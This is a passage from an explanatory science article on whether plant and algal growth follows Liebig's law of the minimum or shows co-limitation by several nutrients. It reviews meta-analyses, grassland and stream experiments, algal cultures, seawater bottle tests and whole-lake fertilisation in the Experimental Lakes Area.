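Harpole and colleagues acknowledge that any threshold is arbitrary. They chose theirs using 124 experiments that reported the variation among replicates as well as the averages. They classified these experiments first with ordinary significance tests at the 5% level, then with many different thresholds. A threshold of 38.5% matched the results of the significance tests most closely. It is therefore roughly the smallest effect that a typical experiment in the collection could distinguish from chance, rather than a biological constant.

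Other experiments can detect smaller effects. *Global meta-analysis shows pervasive phosphorus limitation of aboveground plant production* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2020) calibrated thresholds in a similar way for experiments that added phosphorus on land. The thresholds were about 26% for natural vegetation and 9% for crops. The crop threshold may be lower because plants in a sown field vary less.

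When Harpole and colleagues lowered the threshold for counting a response in their 641 experiments, the share showing independent co-limitation rose sharply, while raising it led to more cases of simultaneous co-limitation or no response. Strict co-limitation fell from about 40% of experiments at a 5% threshold to about 25% when growth had to triple. Simultaneous co-limitation remained common at high thresholds because some communities grew enormously when given both nutrients, by more than 32-fold in the largest cases.

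A lower threshold detects weak but real effects, such as a 30% gain from phosphorus in a community that responds mainly to nitrogen, but it also produces more errors. If neither nutrient has any effect on its own, the control, the nitrogen treatment and the phosphorus treatment differ only by chance, and the control will be the lowest of the three in one experiment out of three. With a threshold close to zero, all of these experiments would look like independent co-limitation.

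A higher threshold doesn't remove the problem, because the experimenter compares both nutrients with the same control. If the control happens to grow 30% less than it should, two nutrients with no effect will each appear to raise growth by 43%. Negative responses became more common at low thresholds, which Harpole and colleagues attribute partly to sampling error. The same error must produce some false gains, so the 40% figure is weak evidence against the law. The 10% figure for independent co-limitation could be too low, because the threshold excludes some real responses, or too high, because some controls happened to grow too little.

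The law also predicts that a site with nitrogen and phosphorus in nearly the proportions plants need should show simultaneous co-limitation, and that a site with a large surplus of one should respond only to the other. Harpole and colleagues tested this on the 75 experiments with suitable data. The ratio of total nitrogen to total phosphorus did not predict whether a site was co-limited, but co-limitation was more common where both totals were low. This is weak evidence against the law, because the totals include nitrogen and phosphorus in forms that plants can't take up, so the supplies available to plants can differ greatly between two sites with the same ratio.

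### When the pair gains less than expected

Allgeier, Rosemond and Layman (2011) analysed part of the same collection. According to Harpole and colleagues, Allgeier's team also found frequent synergy, but reported that antagonism, in which two nutrients together have less effect than expected, was the most common result. The findings differ partly because Allgeier and colleagues worked with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, while Harpole and colleagues calculated their interaction index from the harvests themselves.

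Suppose a community grows 10 units with neither nutrient, 30 with nitrogen, 20 with phosphorus and 50 with both. Nitrogen alone adds 20 units and phosphorus alone adds 10, so the 40 units they add together exceed the sum of 30, which counts as synergy. But nitrogen triples growth and phosphorus doubles it, so multiplying their effects predicts 60 units with both, and the actual 50 counts as antagonism. On either scale, each nutrient raises growth on its own, so the response is still classed as independent co-limitation. Harpole and colleagues therefore argue that sorting experiments by response type is safer than testing for interactions.

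Antagonism would still be harder to explain with the law than synergy. Under the strict minimum rule, at most one of two nutrients can help a uniform plant on its own, and adding both can't give a worse result than adding that one. The combined effect is therefore never smaller than the sum or product of the separate effects. If many communities really do show antagonism, either both nutrients raise growth on their own or one of them does harm.

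Uneven ground can have the same effect. On the two-patch field, where each patch obeys the law, the gains from the two nutrients add up to give a yield of 30 units. Multiplying the proportional gains would give 31.25, so an analysis using logarithms would find antagonism. A count of antagonistic experiments is evidence about how communities respond, and mixtures of plants with different shortages could account for it.

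### The same experiment in 42 grasslands

Pooled experiments differ in doses, nutrients and methods, which may explain some of the variation between sites. The Nutrient Network, a group of ecologists, removed most of these differences by running the same experiment in grasslands around the world. In *Grassland productivity is limited by multiple nutrients*, Fay, Prober and colleagues report on 42 of its sites on five continents. The researchers tested three additions (nitrogen, phosphorus, and potassium with micronutrients) in all eight combinations, including no addition, on plots measuring five metres by five, and harvested samples for three to five years.

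Across all sites and years, nitrogen alone raised growth by 18%, phosphorus alone by 9% and the two together by 40%. Potassium with micronutrients had no significant effect on average, but it raised growth at 24 of the sites, alone or with another nutrient. Someone who saw only the averages would have concluded that grasslands don't need these nutrients. The experiment can't separate the effect of potassium from that of the micronutrients, which the researchers added only in the first year.

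At 31 sites, growth responded to at least one treatment. The other 11, about a quarter of the total, showed no nutrient limitation, close to the 20% without a response in the collection of 641 experiments. This is compatible with the law, since water, cold or an untested nutrient may have limited growth there. It may also have been too early to detect a response. At the 37 sites with complete records for the first three years, the response to the treatments increased each year, and it increased fastest when the treatments included nitrogen. Some grasslands that seemed to respond only to nitrogen may therefore respond to phosphorus later. But each site had seven fertilised treatments, and any of them could have shown a response by chance, so a few of the 31 sites are probably false positives.

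Fay and colleagues found that some pair of nutrients co-limited growth at 24 sites, though the published version of the paper, *Grassland productivity limited by multiple nutrients* (2015), gives 29. These figures are not comparable with the 28% from the larger collection. Fay and colleagues classified co-limitation by comparing the gain from adding two nutrients together with the sum of the gains from adding each alone, so serial limitation could count as synergistic co-limitation. Nitrogen and phosphorus co-limited growth in this broad sense at 25 sites. The combined gain was synergistic, meaning larger than the sum, at 13 of those sites and smaller than the sum at the other 12.

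Sites that responded strongly to one nutrient also tended to respond more strongly to the others, although the correlations were weak. Either low fertility or errors in the controls could explain this. A poor harvest from the control plots makes every treatment at that site look more effective.

### Phosphorus on land, and a counting argument

Hou and colleagues assembled 652 field experiments that added phosphorus on land, from 285 papers. They excluded fertilisers that also contained nitrogen, such as manure and ammonium phosphate. Adding phosphorus raised growth by an average of 34.9% in natural ecosystems and 13.9% in croplands. By their thresholds, a shortage of phosphorus limited growth in 46% of the experiments.

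Hou and colleagues put the average gain from adding phosphorus on land in Elser and colleagues' earlier work at 29%, based on 107 experiments. About 90 of those were in Europe and North America, and in Hou and colleagues' newer collection Europe had the smallest gain, 22%, compared with 51% in Australia. Gains were also larger in experiments that ran longer or added more phosphorus. When Hou and colleagues gave longer experiments more weight, the average for natural ecosystems rose to 48%.

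The small effect in croplands probably reflects decades of fertilising. In France, for example, past fertiliser supplied an average of 82% of the phosphorus in cropland soils. Adding phosphorus in a crop trial can therefore have little effect because earlier farmers have already built up the soil's supply, even where natural vegetation nearby is still short of it.

Hou and colleagues argue that such widespread phosphorus limitation, together with the equally widespread nitrogen limitation found by others, challenges the law of the minimum. Their analysis doesn't establish this by itself, because it covers only phosphorus, and nitrogen could limit different sites. If each site can respond to only one nutrient, the share of sites limited by phosphorus and the share limited by nitrogen can't add up to more than 100%. Phosphorus limited 45% of the natural sites, so the argument works only if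 nitrogen limits more than 55% of comparable sites.

### Iron and zinc in streams

A recent experiment allows this kind of count. Costello, Akinnifesi and colleagues (2026), in *Anaemic Streams*, fixed small cups to the beds of 52 streams in the eastern United States. Each cup released nutrients through a porous glass disc on which algae could grow. After 19 to 29 days, the researchers measured chlorophyll on the discs. Floods, vandalism and burial spoiled the results from 11 streams, and the researchers lost the chlorophyll samples from one more.

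The 38.5% threshold was applied to the remaining 40 streams. In 2021, the zinc treatment also contained cobalt, which can perform some of zinc's functions in cells.

| Nutrient | Streams where it raised growth alone | Streams where it limited growth alone or only with others |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 27 | 30 |
| Phosphorus | 14 | 20 |
| Iron | 17 | 21 |
| Zinc | 9 | 13 |

The four nutrients, each added alone, raised growth in 27, 14, 17 and 9 of the 40 streams, for a total of 67 responses. If each stream could respond to only one nutrient at a time, the total could not exceed 40. Nitrogen and iron account for 44 responses, so at least four streams must have responded to each of them separately. A poor control could produce up to three extra responses in one stream, so at least nine streams would need poor controls to explain the whole excess. These overlapping responses are stronger evidence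 against a single limit on the community than any average.

This result is still not evidence that individual algae violate Liebig's law, and the added metals may not have relieved a shortage of metals. Algae and bacteria need iron for the enzymes that turn nitrate and nitrogen gas into forms they can use. A community that lacks only usable nitrogen could therefore respond either to the ammonium the researchers supplied or to iron, much as a legume short of nitrogen can respond to molybdenum. Once the community had ammonium, extra iron would add little.

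Several results fit this explanation. When streams were co-limited by a metal and either nitrogen or phosphorus, adding both usually produced a smaller gain than the sum of their separate gains, whereas adding nitrogen and phosphorus together most often produced a larger one. Iron limitation was most common where little nitrogen fell from the atmosphere and the water held plenty of phosphorus. It occurred in 14 of the 15 streams with both conditions, but in only 2 of the 17 with high nitrogen deposition and little phosphorus. The metals also had smaller effects than nitrogen. The median gain was 78% in streams limited by iron, 94% in those limited by zinc and 144% in those limited by nitrogen.

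The experiment also casts doubt on how researchers interpret a lack of response. In an earlier review of stream experiments, 43% showed no effect from nitrogen, phosphorus or both. Costello and colleagues note that those streams may have lacked a metal that nobody added. *Beyond N and P* (Bratt, Kazanski and colleagues, 2017) similarly found that other nutrients often mattered as much as nitrogen and phosphorus across 68 fertilisation studies. An experiment that adds only two nutrients can therefore identify a second limiting factor but can't rule out a third.

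### From communities to single plants

The larger collections of experiments can't settle whether individual plants obey the law, because their compilers chose experiments that measured whole communities. Elser and colleagues excluded results for a single species unless it dominated the site or they could average the responses of several species from the same community, and Hou and colleagues used similar criteria. Competition theory predicts co-limitation in a mixed community even when every species obeys the law. The 10% of experiments that found independent co-limitation therefore count only against using the law to predict the growth of a whole community, such as a meadow or a lake.

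There is good evidence that fertilising a plant community changes its mix of species. *Addition of multiple limiting resources reduces grassland diversity* (Harpole, Sullivan and colleagues, 2016) covers 45 sites of the Nutrient Network. Plots given only nitrogen, only phosphorus or only potassium came to differ from one another in their species as much as they differed from the controls, as one would expect if different nutrients favour different species. Diversity also fell as the researchers added more nutrients, including at the 11 sites where total growth was not limited by several nutrients. Some species can therefore gain or lose a lot even when total growth stays the same.

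*Co-limitation of N and P is more prevalent in the Qinghai-Tibetan Plateau* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from 107 publications on the plateau's grasslands. Adding nitrogen increased the aboveground growth of grasses and sedges, reduced that of legumes and had no clear effect on other broad-leaved plants. Adding phosphorus increased only the growth of grasses. Nitrogen had a larger effect than phosphorus on total aboveground growth, and adding both had the largest.

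Dong and colleagues infer from these averages that co-limitation is more common than limitation by either nutrient alone. As with the two groups of lakes, the inference fails because a mixture of nitrogen-limited and phosphorus-limited meadows would give the same ranking. To measure how common co-limitation is, they would have had to classify each site.

Their results also show that the gain from nitrogen was largest at about 25 grams per square metre per year and shrank at higher doses, where the law of the minimum predicts a plateau. The gain was also smaller in longer experiments, perhaps because years of added nitrogen had made phosphorus scarce. In the Nutrient Network, however, the gains grew with time. The law can fit either trend, depending on how soon another nutrient becomes scarce.

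Harpole and colleagues found that experiments with independent co-limitation tended to run longer than others. This could be because plants need time to shift their effort from roots to leaves, or because species that benefit from the new conditions need time to spread. The dominant species changed in Alaskan tundra, for example, while the response to nitrogen and phosphorus increased over 15 years. At Rothamsted, where Lawes began fertilising a hay meadow called Park Grass in 1856, the treatments have produced plots with very different species and more acid soil. Differences in the hay harvest there now reflect these changes as well as the nutrients.

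Measuring groups of organisms separately can help show whether a community's co-limitation comes from a mixture of organisms with different shortages. Costello and colleagues used the colours of algal pigments to estimate the growth of three groups in their streams. Independent co-limitation was the most common form of co-limitation for the whole film of algae, but diatoms were co-limited in fewer than 10% of the streams and responded mainly to nitrogen. This is consistent with such a mixture, although the field instrument was less sensitive than the laboratory measurements and probably missed some responses. Cyanobacteria often showed co-limitation by nitrogen, phosphorus and metals, but they include many species, so this result could also come from a mixture, which only cultures of a single species can rule out.

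## What algal cultures and seawater experiments found

If a culture of a single algal species shows co-limitation, a mixture of species can't be the cause. Researchers can also control every nutrient in a culture and measure how much of each the cells contain. The best-known single-species experiments supported the law of the minimum, but experiments on bottles of natural seawater have often found co-limitation.

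### Algae grown at a fixed rate

The main tool for this work is the chemostat, a culture vessel with a constant inflow of fresh medium and an overflow that removes the same volume, cells included. If the vessel holds one litre and half a litre flows in each day, the overflow removes cells at a rate of 0.5 per day. If the population grows faster than this, it uses up more of the scarcest nutrient and its growth slows, and if it grows more slowly, it shrinks and leaves more nutrient for the remaining cells. The culture therefore settles at a growth rate of 0.5 per day, and the experimenter can measure what cells growing at that rate contain.

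Michael Droop, who worked at the marine station in Millport, Scotland, used chemostats to grow *Monochrysis lutheri*, a single-celled marine alga that needs vitamin B12. He labelled the vitamin with radioactive cobalt so that he could trace it. As Droop reported in *Vitamin B12 and Marine Ecology. IV* (1968), the growth rate did not depend directly on the vitamin's concentration in the water. It depended on the cell quota, the amount inside each cell. Later models usually write this relation as

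growth rate = M × (1 − Q₀/Q)

Here Q is the cell quota, Q₀ is the smallest quota a cell can survive on, and M is the growth rate a cell approaches as its quota becomes very large. A cell with twice the minimum quota grows at 50% of M, and a cell with four times the minimum grows at 75%.

In 1974 Droop reported further chemostat experiments on the same alga, in which he followed phosphorus and vitamin B12 together. Suppose the cells contain twice their minimum quota of phosphorus and five times that of B12. Phosphorus alone would allow growth at 50% of M, and B12 alone 80%. The minimum rule predicts growth at 50% of M, while multiplying the two fractions gives 40%. If the cells then doubled their B12, growth would stay at 50% under the minimum rule but rise from 40% to 45% under the product rule.

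In Droop's algal cultures, the nutrient with the smallest cell quota relative to its own minimum set the growth rate, and the other nutrient had no effect. Rhee reached the same conclusion for nitrogen and phosphorus in 1978. Saito, Goepfert and Ritt (2008), in *Some thoughts on the concept of colimitation*, note that neither researcher found evidence that the two nutrients' effects on growth multiply.

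Under the minimum rule, phosphorus replaces nitrogen as the limiting nutrient when the cell's ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus rises above the ratio of their minimum quotas. The composition of well-fed algae suggests that this critical ratio is usually between 15 and 30 atoms of nitrogen per atom of phosphorus.

Droop's result concerns nutrients already inside the cells, so growth might still respond to either nutrient in the water, as in the two-organ plant. Droop's alga could also adjust somewhat. Its uptake of each nutrient depended on its internal stores as well as on the water, which limited how much of the plentiful nutrient it accumulated. The constants in the formula also differed between cells adapted to slow growth and cells adapted to fast growth.

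Saito and colleagues find the evidence for the minimum rule hard to reconcile with how cells respond to shortages. A starved cell builds more of the proteins that capture scarce nutrients, which takes energy. A cell short of two nutrients should use extra energy for both and grow more slowly than the rule predicts. They suggest that Droop could have missed this effect because algae need so little B12. This is a reasonable objection to his experiment, but it doesn't explain Rhee's result, since algae need much more nitrogen and phosphorus.

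### How sharp the corner is

In *Are microbes colimited by multiple resources?*, Held and Manhart (2024) review work on algae, bacteria and other microbes. They report that measurements of growth rate across many combinations of two nutrients generally contradict the minimum rule. The errors in these measurements are too large to show which of the smoother formulas is right. Few such measurements exist, because researchers have to make them while the cells are still too sparse to change the nutrient concentrations.

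Both sets of results could be accurate if the corner is sharper for some pairs of nutrients than for others. Held and Manhart describe a formula for final yield that allows for this:

yield = (X^q + Y^q)^(1/q)

X and Y are the yields each nutrient could support if the other were plentiful, and q is a negative number that sets how sharp the corner is. When q is −1, this is the reciprocal formula of Greenwood and colleagues without its climate term. As q becomes more negative, the formula approaches the strict minimum.

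Suppose each nutrient could support a yield of 10 units. The strict minimum gives 10, and the formula gives 5 when q is −1 but 9.3 when q is −10. If the second nutrient could support 20 units, the yield with q at −10 would be 10 to within a hundredth of a percent. An organism with q at −10 therefore departs from the law by 7% at most, and only where the two nutrients are almost equally scarce. It would appear to obey the law in an experiment with only a few ratios of the nutrients, or with errors of 10%. Held and Manhart therefore recommend testing many doses of each nutrient, even if this means fewer repeats of each treatment.

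### Nutrients that replace or supply each other

Phosphorus and vitamin B12 have separate roles in a cell, as do nitrogen and phosphorus. Saito and colleagues call a shortage of two such nutrients "independent" co-limitation, whether growth follows the minimum or the product of the two nutrients' effects. They distinguish this from cases in which one nutrient can replace another or a cell needs one nutrient to acquire another. Their label describes what the nutrients do in the cell, whereas Harpole and colleagues use "independent" for a community that responds to each nutrient added alone.

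Zinc and cobalt can replace each other in carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme that helps marine algae obtain carbon dioxide. In diatoms, which are algae with glassy shells, the enzyme works with either metal. If the two metals were interchangeable throughout the cell, growth would follow

growth = A × (Z/K₁ + C/K₂) / (1 + Z/K₁ + C/K₂)

where A is the highest growth rate, Z and C are the concentrations of zinc and cobalt, and K₁ and K₂ are the concentrations at which each metal alone supports half of A. If both metals are at these concentrations, growth is 67% of A. Doubling either one raises it to 75%, and doubling both raises it to 80%. A four-cell experiment precise enough to detect these gains would report independent co-limitation in the sense of Harpole and colleagues. But in the barrel picture, the two metals together form a single stave, and the law could still hold for their combined supply.

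Substitution between metals is usually incomplete, because many proteins accept only one metal. Some diatoms grow best with zinc and can partly replace it with cobalt, while the alga *Emiliania huxleyi* prefers cobalt and can partly replace it with zinc. In *Synechococcus*, a marine cyanobacterium, zinc cannot replace cobalt at all. The Antarctic alga *Phaeocystis antarctica* grows fastest when it has plenty of both. Saito and colleagues model its growth rate as the sum of two parts, 0.27 per day from functions that need both metals and 0.17 per day from functions that either metal can serve. They chose these values to illustrate the idea and did not measure the two parts separately.

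Carbonic anhydrase also illustrates how a shortage of one nutrient can cause a shortage of another. Only about 1% of the inorganic carbon dissolved in seawater is carbon dioxide. Most of the rest is bicarbonate, which turns into carbon dioxide slowly unless the enzyme speeds up the reaction. A diatom short of zinc makes less working enzyme and so has trouble obtaining carbon, even though the water is full of it. Buitenhuis and colleagues expressed this in 2003 with a formula in which zinc changes the half-saturation constant for bicarbonate:

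growth = A × B/(K + B), where K = K₀(1 + k/Z)

B is the concentration of bicarbonate, K₀ is the half-saturation constant when zinc is plentiful, and k is the zinc concentration at which the half-saturation constant is twice K₀. If B equals K₀ and Z equals k, growth is 33% of A. Doubling the zinc raises it to 40%, doubling the bicarbonate raises it to 50%, and doubling both raises it to 57%. Zinc matters little in this formula when carbon is easy to obtain. With 100 times as much bicarbonate, growth would already be 98% of A, and doubling the zinc would add only half a percentage point.

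Cultures have clearly shown both kinds of interaction. Saito and colleagues argue that neither belongs in the dispute over Liebig's law, because that dispute concerns unrelated nutrients. They are right about the inside of the cell, where zinc may increase the supply of carbon as molybdenum increases the supply of nitrogen to a legume. But an experimenter who adds zinc and bicarbonate to the water would find two limiting factors, while a forecast based on the law would allow for only one.

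Iron and light may interact in the same way. Algae capture light with structures that contain a lot of iron, so a cell short of iron also captures less light. It is harder to establish that dim light increases a cell's need for iron. Algae in dim light contain more iron, but this seems to happen because they divide more slowly while taking up iron at the same rate. Saito and colleagues describe a global ocean model that multiplies the effects of iron and light but uses the minimum rule for all other nutrients.

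### Several shortages in one litre of seawater

Many nutrients are scarce in surface seawater. Saito and colleagues estimated how much carbon algae could turn into living matter from the amount of each nutrient in one litre, if everything else were plentiful. They divided the nutrient's concentration by the amount algae need per unit of carbon, which is the same arithmetic as in the barrel.

The amount of growth that the cobalt in seawater can support is uncertain, because it depends on which forms of cobalt an organism can use. The Sargasso Sea, in the western North Atlantic, holds about 20 picomoles of cobalt per litre (a picomole is a trillionth of a mole). Algae short of cobalt contain about 0.4 atoms of it per million atoms of carbon, so the cobalt in a litre could support algae containing about 0.6 milligrams of carbon. However, organic molecules in the water bind about 99% of the cobalt,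 and diatoms and similar algae probably can't use it in that form. The remaining 1% would support only 0.006 milligrams. Cyanobacteria can apparently use bound cobalt, so the same litre may support a hundred times as much cyanobacterial growth before cobalt runs out.

If algae could use only inorganic nitrogen and phosphorus, then nitrogen, phosphorus and iron could each limit their growth in the Sargasso Sea. Saito and colleagues warn that these estimates could vary tenfold, partly because the metal content of cells varies so much. The estimates therefore show more reliably that several nutrients are close to limiting growth than which one is scarcest. They also ignore recycling and new supplies, and the water contained somewhat more carbon than inorganic nitrogen and phosphorus could have supported.

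### What bottles of seawater show

Bottle experiments test directly for nutrient shortages. Researchers on a ship collect seawater with its natural plankton, taking care not to contaminate it with metals, and pour it into bottles. They add nutrients, singly and in combination, to some of the bottles, wait for the plankton to grow, and compare them with the untreated bottles. They usually measure chlorophyll as a proxy for the amount of algae.

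*Global analysis of ocean phytoplankton nutrient limitation reveals high prevalence of co-limitation* (Browning and Moore, 2023) compiled experiments of this kind from around the world. Nitrogen limited growth in the Arctic Ocean in summer and in the subtropical gyres, large systems of rotating currents where surface and deep water mix little. Iron was the most common limit in upwelling regions, where deep water rises to the surface. Nitrogen and iron often co-limited growth in the areas between these regions. Manganese could co-limit growth with iron in parts of the Southern Ocean, and phosphate and cobalt were co-limiting or serially limiting in some places.

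Liebig's law predicts some of this pattern. If nitrogen is scarcer in one region and iron is scarcer in the next, the two must be equally scarce along some line between them. Large doses, measurement error and a mixture of species can all widen that line, so co-limitation over a broad area doesn't show that any one species violates the law.

Browning and Moore also found that algae could grow significantly faster when researchers supplied more kinds of nutrient, regardless of latitude or temperature. Single limitation could also produce this trend. Suppose every water sample lacked just one of five nutrients, and researchers chose which to add at random. One nutrient would be the right one in 20% of samples, and a set of three would include it in 60%, so the average response would increase with the number of nutrients added. Serial limitation would strengthen the trend, because a second nutrient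 helps once the first is plentiful.

Held and Manhart collected 71 published tests for co-limitation of microbes in natural habitats, the largest group of them from marine and fresh water. Researchers claimed to have found co-limitation in 55% of the tests. Held and Manhart compare this with the 28% that Harpole and colleagues found and suggest that researchers are observing co-limitation more often as evidence accumulates. But the two figures measure different things, because Harpole and colleagues applied one threshold and one definition to all their experiments, while the 55% counts the claims in the original papers. The newer collection also covers metals, vitamins and other inputs besides nitrogen and phosphorus.

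These tests also measured whole communities. In the Costa Rica Dome, an upwelling region in the eastern Pacific, algae grew more when researchers added iron with zinc or iron with cobalt. Organic molecules bind nearly all the cobalt in the surface water there. Saito and colleagues think that cyanobacteria, which can use this cobalt but cannot replace it with zinc, were short of iron and cobalt. Diatoms probably lacked iron and either zinc or cobalt. Researchers could not have distinguished between these explanations by measuring only the combined chlorophyll of the two groups.

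### Organisms that supply each other's nutrients

Droop added vitamin B12 to his cultures himself. In the sea, certain bacteria and archaea make it, and about half of the species of algae with cell nuclei need it. These algae can therefore run short of B12 because the microbes that make it are short of something else. In *Community Interaction Co-limitation*, Bannon, Rapp and Bertrand (2022) propose a separate category for such cases.

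For example, a bottle might hold an alga that needs B12 and a bacterium that makes it. The alga has enough nitrogen for 20 units of growth but enough B12 for only 10. The bacterium cannot make more B12 without more cobalt, which every B12 molecule contains. Adding B12 lets the alga grow to 20. Adding enough cobalt for the bacterium to double its output has the same effect after a delay. Adding both still gives 20, because nitrogen then becomes the limit. The alga responds to either addition, even though each organism has only one limiting factor. An experimenter who stopped before the bacterium had made more B12 would miss the effect of cobalt.

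The delay can be longer when the organisms depend on each other. Bacteria feed on organic carbon that algae release, so if the algae are short of iron, the bacteria may lack food and produce too little B12. Adding iron then helps the bacteria only after the algae have grown and released more carbon. In other cases both groups are short of iron and compete for any that the researcher adds. If the bacteria get enough to make more B12, the algae benefit from both the added iron and the extra vitamin.

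Bannon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the microbes that turn nitrogen gas into usable forms. If these microbes lack iron or phosphorus, the rest of the community can run short of nitrogen. This may partly explain why iron helped algae in the American streams.

Bottle experiments have found that B12 limits or co-limits algae in places such as the Ross Sea in Antarctica and the Gulf of Alaska. These experiments are good evidence that the vitamin can be scarce, but less direct evidence of why. To show that the bacteria are the cause, researchers would also have to measure how much B12 the bacteria make and how much the algae need. Both amounts are still poorly known. Some algae can use a less efficient enzyme that doesn't require B12, so a shortage would slow their growth without stopping it.

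### Why cultures and bottles can disagree

Researchers usually start a laboratory culture with one nutrient scarce and the rest plentiful, which makes co-limitation unlikely. In *Fast Detection of Nutrient Limitation in Macroalgae and Seagrass with Nutrient-Induced Fluorescence*, den Haan, Huisman and colleagues (2013) used the same method on starved cultures and wild plants. When a plant takes up a nutrient it lacks, the light its chlorophyll gives off changes within minutes. They kept pieces of sea lettuce for three weeks in seawater enriched with either nitrogen or phosphorus, but not both. Nine of the ten nitrogen-starved samples did not respond to phosphate, and none of the eight phosphorus-starved samples responded to nitrogen.

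Wild samples of another seaweed, *Lobophora variegata*, which den Haan and colleagues collected from coral reefs around Curaçao, responded to both nutrients. The difference may be because the laboratory treatment had pushed the sea lettuce far from a balanced supply, whereas the reef might have supplied the two nutrients in nearly the right proportions. The wild samples might also have contained a mixture of leaves with different shortages. The method measures a change in photosynthesis, not growth, and it misses many shortages. Even after six to ten days of starvation, only 60–70% of the sea lettuce samples responded to the nutrient they lacked.

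The result also depends on when the algae are sampled, because different nutrients can limit growth rate and final size. For example, a bottle might start with 1 unit of a single species that doubles every two days, or every day if iron is added. The nitrogen already in the bottle supports 8 units, and adding the experimenter's dose of nitrogen raises this to 64. The table shows the amount of algae at four times.

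| Day | Neither | Iron alone | Nitrogen alone | Both | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | Single limitation by iron |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 | Serial limitation, iron first |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 64 | Simultaneous co-limitation |
| 12 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 64 | Single limitation by nitrogen |

Four researchers who sampled these bottles on different days could reach four different conclusions, each correct for its day. In a settled chemostat, by contrast, extra nutrient in the inflow raises the number of cells but not their growth rate, because the outflow sets that rate.

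Nutrients stored inside cells can also hide a shortage. Each division halves a cell's quota unless the cell takes up more of the nutrient, so a cell with eight times its minimum quota can divide almost three times on its stores alone. Algae can store especially large surpluses of metals relative to their needs, so a short experiment may miss a metal shortage that would appear a few days later.

Laboratory work can establish which kinds of co-limitation are possible. *Iron–Nutrient Interactions within Phytoplankton* argues that how much they matter in nature also depends on nutrient supply and on competition, symbiosis, parasitism and predation.

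### What bottles leave out

The amount of algae in a bottle depends on both growth and losses, but most experiments measure only the net change. If added iron raises a species' growth rate from 0.4 to 0.8 per day, and tiny grazing animals increase their consumption by the same amount, the net change stays the same and the species appears not to need iron.

This happened with *Prochlorococcus*, a very small cyanobacterium, in parts of the ocean where iron is scarce. Standard bottle experiments suggested that iron did not limit cyanobacteria there. Mann and Chisholm (2000) instead measured growth from the stages of the cells' division cycle, and found that adding iron doubled the growth rate of *Prochlorococcus*. According to Saito and colleagues, its grazers responded almost immediately and kept its numbers down. Diatoms, by contrast, multiplied rapidly after researchers added iron, partly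 because their grazers had not yet caught up. The bottle experiments therefore exaggerated the importance of iron to diatoms relative to cyanobacteria.

A sealed bottle also cuts off the supply of new nutrients. In the sea, wind brings dust that contains iron, mixing brings up deep water, and microbes recycle nutrients from dead cells. Metals bound to other molecules are another source. In some cultures, researchers add a chemical that binds most of a metal and releases it as the algae take up the free metal. The rate of release limits how fast the algae grow at first, but once they have used up the store, the total amount of metal limits how many of them there can be. Organic molecules in seawater may similarly release zinc much faster than cobalt, which they bind far more strongly. A nutrient that looks scarce in one litre of seawater may be less limiting if the sea replaces it quickly.

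The limits can also change during a season. Saito and colleagues suggest a possible sequence for the Ross Sea in spring. The water holds plenty of nutrients when the ice retreats, but growing algae might first run short of iron, then of zinc and cobalt as well, and finally of carbon dioxide. Bottle experiments at each stage would identify different limiting factors, but none could show how the bloom itself had changed the supply. To include these processes, researchers have to fertilise open water, as they have done by adding nutrients to whole lakes and iron to patches of ocean.

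## What fertilising whole lakes and patches of ocean found

The air, the mud and newly arrived species can change the supply of a nutrient in open water over months or years, unlike in a sealed bottle. The longest-running experiment in fertilising open water is in the Experimental Lakes Area, a group of more than 50 small lakes in northwestern Ontario. Canadian government scientists equipped the area for research in the winter of 1968–69.

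Researchers fertilised whole lakes to get evidence for a policy decision. Sewage, farm runoff and phosphate detergents were feeding dense growths of algae in North American lakes, a condition called eutrophication. In 1971 a joint Canadian and American commission recommended cutting phosphorus. *Reducing Phosphorus to Curb Lake Eutrophication is a Success* (Schindler, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) recounts how the detergent industry publicised papers that blamed carbon instead. Bottle tests seemed to support the industry's claim.

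### Carbon, phosphorus and a curtain

Lake 227 was a good place to test the carbon theory because its water held very little dissolved carbon. It covers 5 hectares and is 4.4 metres deep on average. In June 1969 researchers began adding nitrogen and phosphorus every week that the lake was free of ice. For the first few years they added 12 grams of nitrogen per gram of phosphorus, well above the 7 grams that algae need.

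Short tests showed that the algae lacked carbon for most of the summer, yet they multiplied in proportion to the phosphorus because carbon dioxide from the air made up the shortfall. *Eutrophication of lakes cannot be controlled by reducing nitrogen input* (Schindler, Hecky and colleagues, 2008) reports that the lack of carbon slowed photosynthesis from day to day but did not limit how much algae the lake eventually held. A bottle test that measured photosynthesis over a few hours would therefore have given the wrong prediction for the size of the bloom.

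In 1973 the researchers divided Lake 226 in two with a plastic curtain. Until 1980 they added carbon and nitrogen to both basins, but phosphorus only to the northeast one. Large blooms soon formed there but not in the other basin. The lake recovered within a few years after fertilising ended, according to *Eutrophication and Warming Drive Algal Community Shifts in Synchronised Time Series* (2025).

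The contrast between the basins helped persuade governments to control phosphorus, but a full factorial experiment would also have included a basin given phosphorus without nitrogen and one left unfertilised. The result shows that phosphorus increases growth in water that already receives nitrogen. Single limitation by phosphorus would produce this result, but so would serial limitation and both kinds of co-limitation. Schindler (2012) also reports in *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes* that the curtain leaked several times, so phosphorus from the other basin may have caused any increase in algae in the nitrogen-only basin.

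Experiments in other lakes in the area tested some of the combinations of nutrients that the curtain experiment did not. Lake 302 North received nitrogen alone, as nitric acid, from 1981 to 1986. Nitrate built up in the water, but the algae did not respond. In Lake 304 the researchers added phosphorus, nitrogen and carbon in 1971–72, which caused a bloom. They stopped only the phosphorus in 1973–74, and the algae quickly fell to nearly their original level. When they resumed phosphorus in 1975–76, this time with nitrate, the algae returned. The Lake 304 experiment is better evidence for policy than the curtain experiment because it tests the effect of cutting phosphorus but not nitrogen.

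### Lake 227 without added nitrogen

The researchers then tested whether phosphorus alone could sustain a bloom. In 1975 they cut the nitrogen they added to Lake 227 by about two-thirds, and in 1990 they stopped adding it, while keeping the phosphorus roughly constant. The table gives the doses and two measurements from Schindler and colleagues.

| Years | Nitrogen added (kg per year) | Phosphorus added (kg per year) | Total nitrogen in the water (micrograms per litre) | Nitrogen fixed from the air (grams per square metre per year) |
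|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1974 | 249–308 | 21–25 | 825 | Negligible |
| 1975–1989 | 110 | 20–24 | About 1,200 from 1978 | 0.5–0.6 by the late 1980s |
| 1990–2005 | 0 | 24–25, but 32 in 1998 | Fell slowly to about 800 | About 2 in 2004–2005 |

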